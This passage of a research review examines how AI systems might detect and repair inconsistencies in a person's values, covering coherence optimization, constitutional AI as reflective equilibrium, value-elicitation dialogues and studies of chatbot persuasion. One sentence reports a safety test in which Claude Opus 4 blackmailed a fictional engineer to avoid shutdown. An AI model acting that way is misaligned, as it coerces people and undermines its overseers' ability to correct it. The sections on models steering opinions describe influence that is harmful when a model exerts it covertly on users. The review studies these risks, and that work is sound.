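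### Coherence as joint likelihood

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a general theory of such methods. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model would give all of them:

χ = Σ log<sub>2</sub> P(*a*<sub>*n*</sub> | *a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

The model predicts the first answer on its own, the second given the first, and so on. In theory the order makes no difference, though for real language models this is only approximately true. Reversing the sign of χ gives the number of bits needed to describe the answers to someone who has the same model, so coherent answers have short descriptions.

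Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody else uses it on either. The others put mustard or some other sauce on burgers, and ketchup or some other sauce on chips, with 17.5% of people choosing each of the four combinations. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on chips. But mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers because it is the most common pair, even though putting mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips is not inconsistent.

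Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method, to find coherent answers. The program picks a question at random, deletes its answer, draws a new one from the model's probabilities given all the other answers, and repeats. A setting called β controls how strongly the program favours probable answers. In the long run, the program returns mayonnaise on both about 30% of the time when β is 1, and about 98% when β is 10.

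This procedure resembles reflective equilibrium, because the program revises every answer, whether a principle or a verdict, in light of the others. Qiu and colleagues treat a debate as the case with two questions, where one answer argues for a claim and the other argues against it. They describe the most coherent pair as a reflective equilibrium, in which each argument anticipates the other. But their score doesn't penalise departures from what the person first believed, as the faithfulness term of the achievement function does.

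Their experiments, which they call preliminary, mostly concern accuracy. On school maths problems that the program had not used while resampling, a small language model improved from about 30% correct to between 38% and 40%. In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to harder problems and wrong solutions meant to convince. A much smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it judged each solution on its own. But when it read them alongside solutions to related problems, the probabilities of the honest ones rose more. This is some evidence that comparing answers reveals errors that are hard to see when reading one answer at a time, although GPT-5 wrote the deceptive solutions on request.

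### What the accuracy theorem promises

Qiu and colleagues' main theorem covers a procedure that already knows *N* correct answers. It chooses a full set of answers that agrees with as many of these as possible and also has a short description under some model, called the prior. The theorem guarantees a minimum accuracy, which holds except with a small probability δ. The part of this minimum that depends on the prior is approximately

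−√(2 / (*N* log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ))) · KL(source ‖ prior).

The KL divergence measures how far the prior's probabilities are from those of the source, the process that produced the correct answers. The guarantee is therefore best when the prior is closest to the source. Qiu and colleagues recommend pretrained models because these models have learned from the largest available sample of text.

The theorem requires δ to be so small that log<sub>2</sub>(1/δ) is much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the whole set of answers. This makes the guarantee weak. Suppose a survey has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the prior gives each correct answer a probability of 80%. Describing the answers takes about 32 bits. If "much larger" means ten times larger, the guaranteed minimum is above zero only when the procedure has more than about 640 known answers. With 1,000 known answers, the minimum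 is at most 20%, and each additional bit of divergence lowers it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that a method with the best worst-case guarantee may do worse than others on ordinary problems, and that they have not compared theirs with the alternatives. The theorem also does not cover a program that maximises coherence without using any known answers. They conjecture that this often gives the same result, because the prior already contains what the program learned in training, but they offer only an informal argument for it.

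### Constitutions as reflective equilibrium

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) applies a philosophical method to the way companies train AI assistants. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels described in 1979, a person tries to make their moral principles and their judgments about particular cases fit with each other and with background theories about people and society. These theories need independent support so that they can expose prejudices that the principles and judgments share.

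Brophy's main example is constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticises and revises its answers by these principles, then learns from another model's judgments about which answers follow them best. In Brophy's comparison, the raw training text corresponds to a person's first intuitions, and the examples that people have selected or ranked correspond to considered judgments. The model's final behaviour corresponds to moral principles, and the constitution corresponds mostly to a background theory. Repeated rounds of training correspond to the adjustments that lead to equilibrium.

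Brophy acknowledges that the comparison fails in an important respect. In reflective equilibrium a judgment can overturn a principle, but in constitutional AI, as he describes it, the constitution stays fixed and only the model's behaviour changes. He therefore proposes a score for how well a model's judgments agree with its principles and with ethical theories. If the score stayed low, people would review the constitution.

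Brophy's paper reports no experiment, but it cites a safety test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. This is evidence that training can leave a gap between principles and behaviour, but not that revising the principles would close it. Wen and colleagues came closer to testing half of his proposal. They had a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", then used the labels to train an assistant. On average, this assistant did as well as one trained on high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The three standards stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment did not test whether verdicts can improve principles.

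Brophy suggests computing the score with software that detects contradictions or measures similarity of meaning. Contradiction detection is relevant, but similarity is a poor guide to consistency. "Family comes before work" and "work comes before family" are similar sentences that conflict. Lena's views on family and on jazz are consistent even though they have little in common.

His proposal also concerns a constitution for a widely used product, and he wants many groups to contribute to it. If designers used the same method to repair Lena's values and relied on a background theory that only they accept, they would impose their views on her, even if the theory were well supported.

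### Common views and consistent views

When Qiu and colleagues' theorem is applied to one person's values, the correct answers come from that person. A pretrained model has learned from millions of writers, so it is close to the person only if the person resembles those writers. A high coherence score may then mean that many people hold this combination of views, not that the views are consistent.

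Ann, who values counting grass above all else but sees no reason to buy a calculator, shows the difference. Suppose she answers five yes-or-no questions about counting grass, the last being whether she has reason to buy a calculator for it. In the model, one person in 1,000 is devoted to counting grass and says yes to each question with 95% probability, while everyone else says no to each with 95% probability. These invented figures make it possible to calculate both scores, in bits, where higher is better.

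| Ann's answers | Joint likelihood (Qiu and colleagues) | Mutual predictability (Wen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| As she gave them: four yes, no to the calculator | −14.39 | −11.30 |
| Yes to all five | −10.34 | −0.42 |
| No to all five | −0.37 | −0.37 |

Both scores show that something is wrong with Ann's original answers. She could remove the conflict by buying the calculator or by giving up the grass. Her own ranking favours buying the calculator, but joint likelihood favours giving up the grass by almost exactly 10 bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of 1,000, so the whole difference comes from how few people share Ann's passion.

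Mutual predictability gives a near tie, because it measures how well each answer fits the others and hardly penalises the set for being rare. Wen and colleagues' experiments do not show this advantage of their score. But a near tie does not favour Ann's ranking either, and the result may depend on which question the program happens to pick first.

Resampling one answer at a time has the same problem. With β at 1, the first step gives Ann a reason to buy a calculator about 19% of the time. About 57% of the time, it changes one of the four answers she gave in favour of counting grass. In the long run, she says yes to at least three of the five questions only 0.2% of the time. Qiu and colleagues prove that the program's long-run results depend on the model and on β but not on the starting answers, as long as the program can reach every set of answers. It would therefore eventually treat Ann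 and Lena identically if they used it for the same questions.

Qiu and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their method might settle on a conspiracy theory. They reply that a pretrained model has learned enough to assign most coherent falsehoods a low probability. They say this requires the true answers to be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. Ann's repaired answers don't meet this requirement, since they take 10.3 bits to describe and an average set takes about 1.4, so the objection follows from their own theory.

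Their reply works much better for facts than for values. Many people have written about the same cities and chemical reactions, so their writing is evidence of what those are like. Their writing is evidence of Ann's values only to the extent that she resembles them. Qiu and colleagues also say that the moral defence of slavery was exposed by its incoherence with new ideas, such as universal human rights. But a model trained on the writings of a slaveholding society might well have assigned abolition a lower probability than the defence of slavery.

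Unusual combinations of ordinary views cause the same difficulty. A vegetarian who defends deer hunting may seem inconsistent, because few people hold both views. But if she objects to keeping animals in captivity and not to killing them, her views don't conflict. It would be an error for a model to change one of them just because it is rare among people who hold the other.

### A taste for poems about the sun

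A trial by Wen and colleagues tests part of this objection. They had a language model write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and stipulated that this poem was always the better one. The labelling model's only instruction was to judge which poem was better, and its choices were no more accurate than random guessing.

The researchers expected this, since they had designed the task to be impossible. They say the method can recover only concepts already salient to the model, whose idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. Yet the imagined reader's taste is perfectly consistent, because one rule settles every pair and no cycle can arise. The trial therefore shows that searching for coherence among a model's own labels can miss a coherent preference.

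The program never saw any of the reader's choices, so this does not show that the method would overrule a preference she had stated. An experiment on misconceptions by Wen and colleagues is more relevant. They started the search with labels that were all correct, all random or all wrong. Even the all-wrong start lowered accuracy only moderately, because the program can go back and change early labels. That helps when the early labels are factual errors, but it could also remove the reader's own choices if those were the early labels.

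### Conditioning on the person's own answers

The obvious reply is to give the model more information about the person. Qiu and colleagues say that the prior can be any trainable model, including a model of human preferences. A prior fitted to Ann would need fewer bits to describe her true answers, so it would give a better guarantee. This argument comes from the theory; their experiments used general-purpose language models, not models of particular people.

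In the invented example, the reply works well. With the same model and the same five answers from Ann, the program can treat the answers as evidence about her instead of resampling them to get more probable ones. It can then infer an 87% probability that she is devoted to counting grass. If asked again about the calculator, such a person would say yes with a probability of about 84%.

It still has to decide which answer to change. If it holds the four answers about counting fixed, it has a 94% chance of telling her to buy the calculator. If it holds the answer about the calculator and three of the others fixed, it has a 71% chance of changing the remaining answer about counting. Choosing which answers to hold fixed amounts to choosing an order of entrenchment. Ann has given such an order by valuing grass above all else, but the model's probabilities do not provide one for people who haven't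 given their own.

A model also needs more evidence to recognize rarer values. In the example, each yes multiplies the odds that Ann is devoted to grass by 19, and each no divides them by 19. If one person in 1,000 is devoted to grass, devotion becomes the more likely explanation once Ann gives three more yeses than noes. If one in a million is, it takes five more. If the model has never learned that such people exist, it may treat all her answers as mistakes, however many she gives.

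Another experiment by Qiu and colleagues suggests that a model may also carry over the wrong things from one answer to another. They resampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The emotional answers changed little, but the scientific ones gradually took on their style, until one described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". The researchers call this setup lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave weaker results in the same direction. The experiment measured style rather than values, but if Lena writes tenderly about her father, a model might use the same tone in her other answers without working out what her concern for him commits her to.

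A good test of conditioning would report results separately for people with unusual values, because an overall average can hide their results. In the larger kidney study, statistical models of different people agreed nearly as often as models of the same person from different sessions. A program given no information about an individual could therefore look almost as accurate as one that had it. To find out whether conditioning helps someone like Ann, researchers would need to compare the program's predictions with answers it was not given, from people who disagree with the majority.

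## Language models that question a person about their values

A language model can point out a conflict to Lena in conversation and let her resolve it. She can then give reasons that a program given only her answers would miss, such as Maya's parents being in good health. But the model chooses the questions, and these may change her values as well as reveal them.

### A dialogue about respect

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) presents a system that learns what one person means by a value such as respect. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) sets out the same method as an algorithm. In their main example, the user watches recordings of a simulated farm with four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. One agent earns points for picking apples but none for collecting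 rubbish, and the user judges whether it treats its neighbours respectfully.

1. The program sorts more than 1,000 recordings into groups of similar ones and picks the most typical recording from each group, so that the user sees varied behaviour.
2. It asks whether the agent acts respectfully in each of these, and the user explains their answer in one to three sentences.
3. A language model reads the explanations alongside text versions of the recordings. It suggests which features the user is relying on and lists others they could consider. For example, it might suggest that the user cares about whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and then mention stealing apples and picking up rubbish.
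4. The user says whether the suggestion is right and whether the other features matter. If their view has changed, they can judge the first recordings again.
5. The model estimates how likely the user is to call each recording in a second collection respectful. The program asks about the one with the greatest uncertainty, adds the answer to the conversation, and repeats this until every uncertainty is below a set threshold.

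The uncertainty of a recording is

U = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|.

The finished reward model is a language model with the whole conversation in its prompt. To score a new case, it takes a text version of the case and picks the label it assigns the higher probability.

The system's last step can find contradictions, although the system does not search for them. Suppose a user has said that respect means both staying in one's own orchard and clearing up rubbish. An agent that clears up rubbish in a neighbour's orchard meets the second condition but not the first. If the model gives "respectful" a probability of 55% and "disrespectful" 45%, the uncertainty is 0.9, so the program is likely to ask the user about this case.

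Unlike the formal models of reflective equilibrium, a dialogue can also add a new principle. Lena could tell the language model that family comes before work only when a relative is ill, or the model could suggest this to her.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Blair and colleagues tested the system at the University of Waterloo. In one study, 21 people discussed respect on the farm for an average of 16 minutes. In the other, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice would harm someone. To save time, the researchers allowed only one return to the first examples and one round of questions about uncertain cases. Each participant then labelled 50 more cases, and the researchers used 20 of them for testing.

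The researchers compared the system with a language model that had the participants' explanations but not the discussion of features. They also trained small neural networks on 30 of each person's labels.

| Method | Respect | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

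The figures for respect give equal weight to accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue did best on respect, although it used only four examples per person. Participants disagreed about what respect required. They mentioned 12 features between them, and only one pair relied on the same set. People agreed more about the car, where networks with enough labels did better than the dialogue.

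The dialogue's advantage over explanations alone was 9 percentage points for respect, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. For the car it was 12 points, but with nine participants the interval ran from 4 to 27. The two papers report the same results but describe the simpler method differently. In the 2024 paper, it used only explanations from the first stage. In the 2025 paper, it also used examples from the stage that looks for uncertain cases. If the 2024 description is correct, the dialogue's extra examples could account for part of its advantage.

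A larger problem is that participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Suppose someone starts out thinking that respect is only about boundaries. The model mentions rubbish, and she decides that it matters too and labels the test cases accordingly. The full system has this exchange in its prompt, so it can predict her new labels, and its score improves because it predicted a view that it helped to produce.

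The interviews suggest that the dialogue changed participants' views to some extent. Five of the 21 participants in the respect study said that the model's suggestions had made them reconsider or clarify their definition, and two of these had begun to think about respect in new ways. Another participant kept their original view. In the car study, only one of the nine participants went back to the first examples, yet the dialogue did better than explanations alone. This is some evidence that the discussion also helps people express views they already hold. To separate the two effects, Blair and colleagues would also have needed labels from before the dialogue.

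### Other ways of showing people their values

A chatbot called Day infers people's values from casual conversations and presents them in a structured interview. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) explains that users can accept, revise or reject the values Day infers. In the study of Day, *AI and My Values* (2026), 13 of the 20 participants were convinced afterwards that AI can understand human values. Their confidence does not show that Day inferred their values accurately, and it could make people more willing to accept inaccurate inferences.

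CONSIDER, a prototype from *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026), takes the user through a structured moral disagreement. Language models then summarise where the two sides agreed and differed, and assess the user's "epistemic humility", including how far they acknowledged uncertainty. The exercise could help people clarify their values, but the assessment applies a standard they may not share. Someone with a firm, well-considered conviction, for example, might acknowledge very little uncertainty.

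Systems also differ in whether they suggest reasons. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model lists reasons that a large and diverse group of people might have for choosing each of two options, with the same number of reasons for each. This keeps the list from favouring one option by length, but the reasons still come from what the model has learned about people in general. The interviewer in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026), which questioned 1,058 people about AI and the economy, was instructed not to suggest possible answers. Such an interviewer is less likely to give Lena reasons that are not her own, but it also would not mention the distinction between sick and healthy parents if she had not thought of it herself.

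A dialogue designed for repair would go further than these systems by listing the contradictions in what Lena had said and asking her which statement to revise, much as Benjamin and colleagues' questionnaire did with retirement plans.

### How the questions can decide the answer

Suppose a model asks Lena about the three comparisons in her cycle, one at a time, and stops as soon as she gives one up. Suppose also that she is equally unsure of all three and has a 30% chance of giving up each one she is asked about. The table shows how often each job would come first.

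| Order of questions | Job A | Job B | Job C | Cycle remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or C, then C or A, then A or B | 21% | 15% | 30% | 34% |
| A or B, then C or A, then B or C | 21% | 30% | 15% | 34% |

Lena's standpoint is the same in both rows, but reversing the order doubles the chance of one job and halves the chance of another. Asking her about all three comparisons before she revises any would remove this effect.

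Wording can matter in a similar way. "Is the work at B worth being so far from your father?" and "Is a shorter drive worth giving up the work at B?" make the same comparison but invite different answers. What the model reminds her of can matter too. She once turned down £18,000 a year to stay near her family, and she was miserable the last time she was short of money. Both facts are relevant, so a model could steer her towards C by mentioning the first, or towards A by mentioning the second, without telling her anything false.

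A model can influence Lena without imposing a value on her, for example by reminding her of something she already cares about and so helping her act on it. The model steers her, and so imposes a value, when the result of the dialogue depends on the model's choices and nothing she accepts favours one result over another. The dialogue also fails to track her standpoint if the model changes her mind with a false claim, because on Street's account her reasons depend on the actual facts.

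### Models with instructions to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models can change people's opinions when used to persuade. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. In the first two studies, the models raised agreement by 13.9 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and could earn bonuses for doing well.

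The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to about the level of debaters who had practised against the AI. A chatbot that asks short questions may therefore have less influence than one that makes long arguments, but the shorter replies still moved opinions by nearly 10 points.

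Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Lena's impression that a model had been honest with her would therefore be weak evidence that her revision was based on facts.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. A chatbot then discussed four of the acts with each person for five minutes each, arguing for leniency if the person's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four acts, a different chatbot talked about neutral topics, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

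When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation for the changes, but choosing at random which way the chatbot argued would have been a better safeguard.

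This kind of influence may not require giving reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice affected people's judgments about sacrificing one person to save five, even when it came without an argument. People who follow advice given without an argument learn nothing new about what their other values support, unless they already have reason to trust the adviser.

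### Influence without instructions to persuade

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied a model that was never told to persuade, which is closer to how a system for clarifying values would normally work. They asked 616 people in the UK to place feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most participants then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views alone. The researchers gave the model one of the two positions to maintain, or no position.

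| Model's position | Effect on opinion, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Not far enough | −0.96 |
| Too far | +0.38 |
| None | −0.37 |

Even without a position to argue for, the model moved people towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough. The shift was small on an 11-point scale, but larger among people who had disagreed with that view. The control group makes it less likely that people changed their minds just by putting their views into words. However, participants may have been reluctant to express an unpopular opinion after the conversation, and the study covers only one topic and one model, which is no longer in use.

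This is not yet evidence that neutral questions change opinions, because the model also introduced new facts or examples in 73% of the conversations where it had no position, and it almost always reframed something the person had said. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) examines questions more directly. Among people who changed their opinion during a discussion with a model, the model's most common technique was to ask what they thought about some aspect of the topic. The study reports a 45% success rate for these questions in shifting opinions, close to the 50% for logical arguments. But it included only people who had changed their minds and did not assign techniques at random, so other parts of the discussion could have caused the changes.

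Asking people whether they felt influenced is unlikely to show whether they were. In Frantzi and colleagues' experiment, participants found the model about equally persuasive whatever its position, although its actual effects differed. Flattering or overly agreeable behaviour by the model was associated with finding it persuasive and feeling that it agreed with them, but not with opinion change. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that respondents rated an AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality. This shows that people accept such interviews, but it doesn't show whether the interviewer changed their opinions.

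### Tests for steering

Since people cannot reliably detect steering themselves, researchers would have to vary the dialogue and see whether the results change.

| Test | Sign of steering | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the questions | Different revisions | None of these dialogue studies |
| Give models different instructions | Revisions that follow the instructions | Frantzi and colleagues |
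| Ask again after a delay | Revisions that fade | Hackenburg and colleagues; Teng and colleagues |
| Raise placebo conflicts | Revisions where nothing conflicts | Benjamin and colleagues, using a questionnaire |
| Let people keep a conflict | Far fewer revisions than without this option | Several questionnaire studies offered the option, but did not compare results without it |

Reversing the order of the questions would be easy, but detecting an effect would take many participants. If the effect were as large as in Lena's example, where the chance of job C changes from 30% to 15%, researchers would need more than 100 people for each order to have a good chance of detecting it. Blair and colleagues' studies were much smaller. Such a comparison would test the procedure in general. To find out whether the order affected Lena's own answers, a researcher could ask her the same questions in reverse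 some weeks later, although she might remember her earlier answers.

A more demanding test would instruct three models to each argue for giving up a different comparison in Lena's cycle. If she gave up the same one every time, this would be good evidence that her standpoint settles which one to give up, much like a comparison that survives every acceptable order of entrenchment. If she gave up whichever one the model argued against, her standpoint might leave the question open, or a persuasive model might have led her away from what she has most reason to do.

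The models would have to argue equally well, which is hard to arrange. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed, compared with only 24% when it argued the opposite. Agreement between models can also mislead, because models with different instructions may share an underlying tendency.

A test like this involves trying to mislead some participants, so researchers would need to tell them so afterwards. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a model raised or lowered belief in a conspiracy theory depending on its instructions. The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened, and a model rebutted the false claims. These participants' belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. This method works for false claims, but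 a model that talked Lena into caring less about her family may not have made any, so she would have to reconsider the whole question.

Changes in people's views mostly faded in one study and lasted in another. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In Teng and colleagues' study, the moral judgments were still at about their new level after two weeks. But the chatbot had chosen which way to push by checking whether a rating was above or below 5, so a lasting change can still be the result of steering. Fading doesn't prove steering either, since people also forget good reasons. Lena will also probably have to accept a job before anyone can ask her again.

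As a placebo test, the model could tell Lena that her verdicts about her brother and Maya conflict, even though the father's illness explains the difference. If she points this out and keeps both verdicts, she is judging the supposed conflict for herself. If she revises one as readily as she would in a real conflict, she may be deferring to the model. The model should describe real and false conflicts in the same words, which Benjamin and colleagues' questionnaire did not do. The test matters because a language model may wrongly flag an unusual combination of views as a contradiction.

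Blair and colleagues' system lets people reject its suggestions, but it cannot record that a person wants to leave a case undecided. In its full form, it keeps asking questions until the model is confident about every case, and the finished reward model must give each case one of two labels. One participant in the car study reported relying on "first instinct" or "vibes" in three or four difficult dilemmas. The participant may have had reasons that were hard to put into words, or may have had no settled view. A third label for undecided cases would let the system record the difference.
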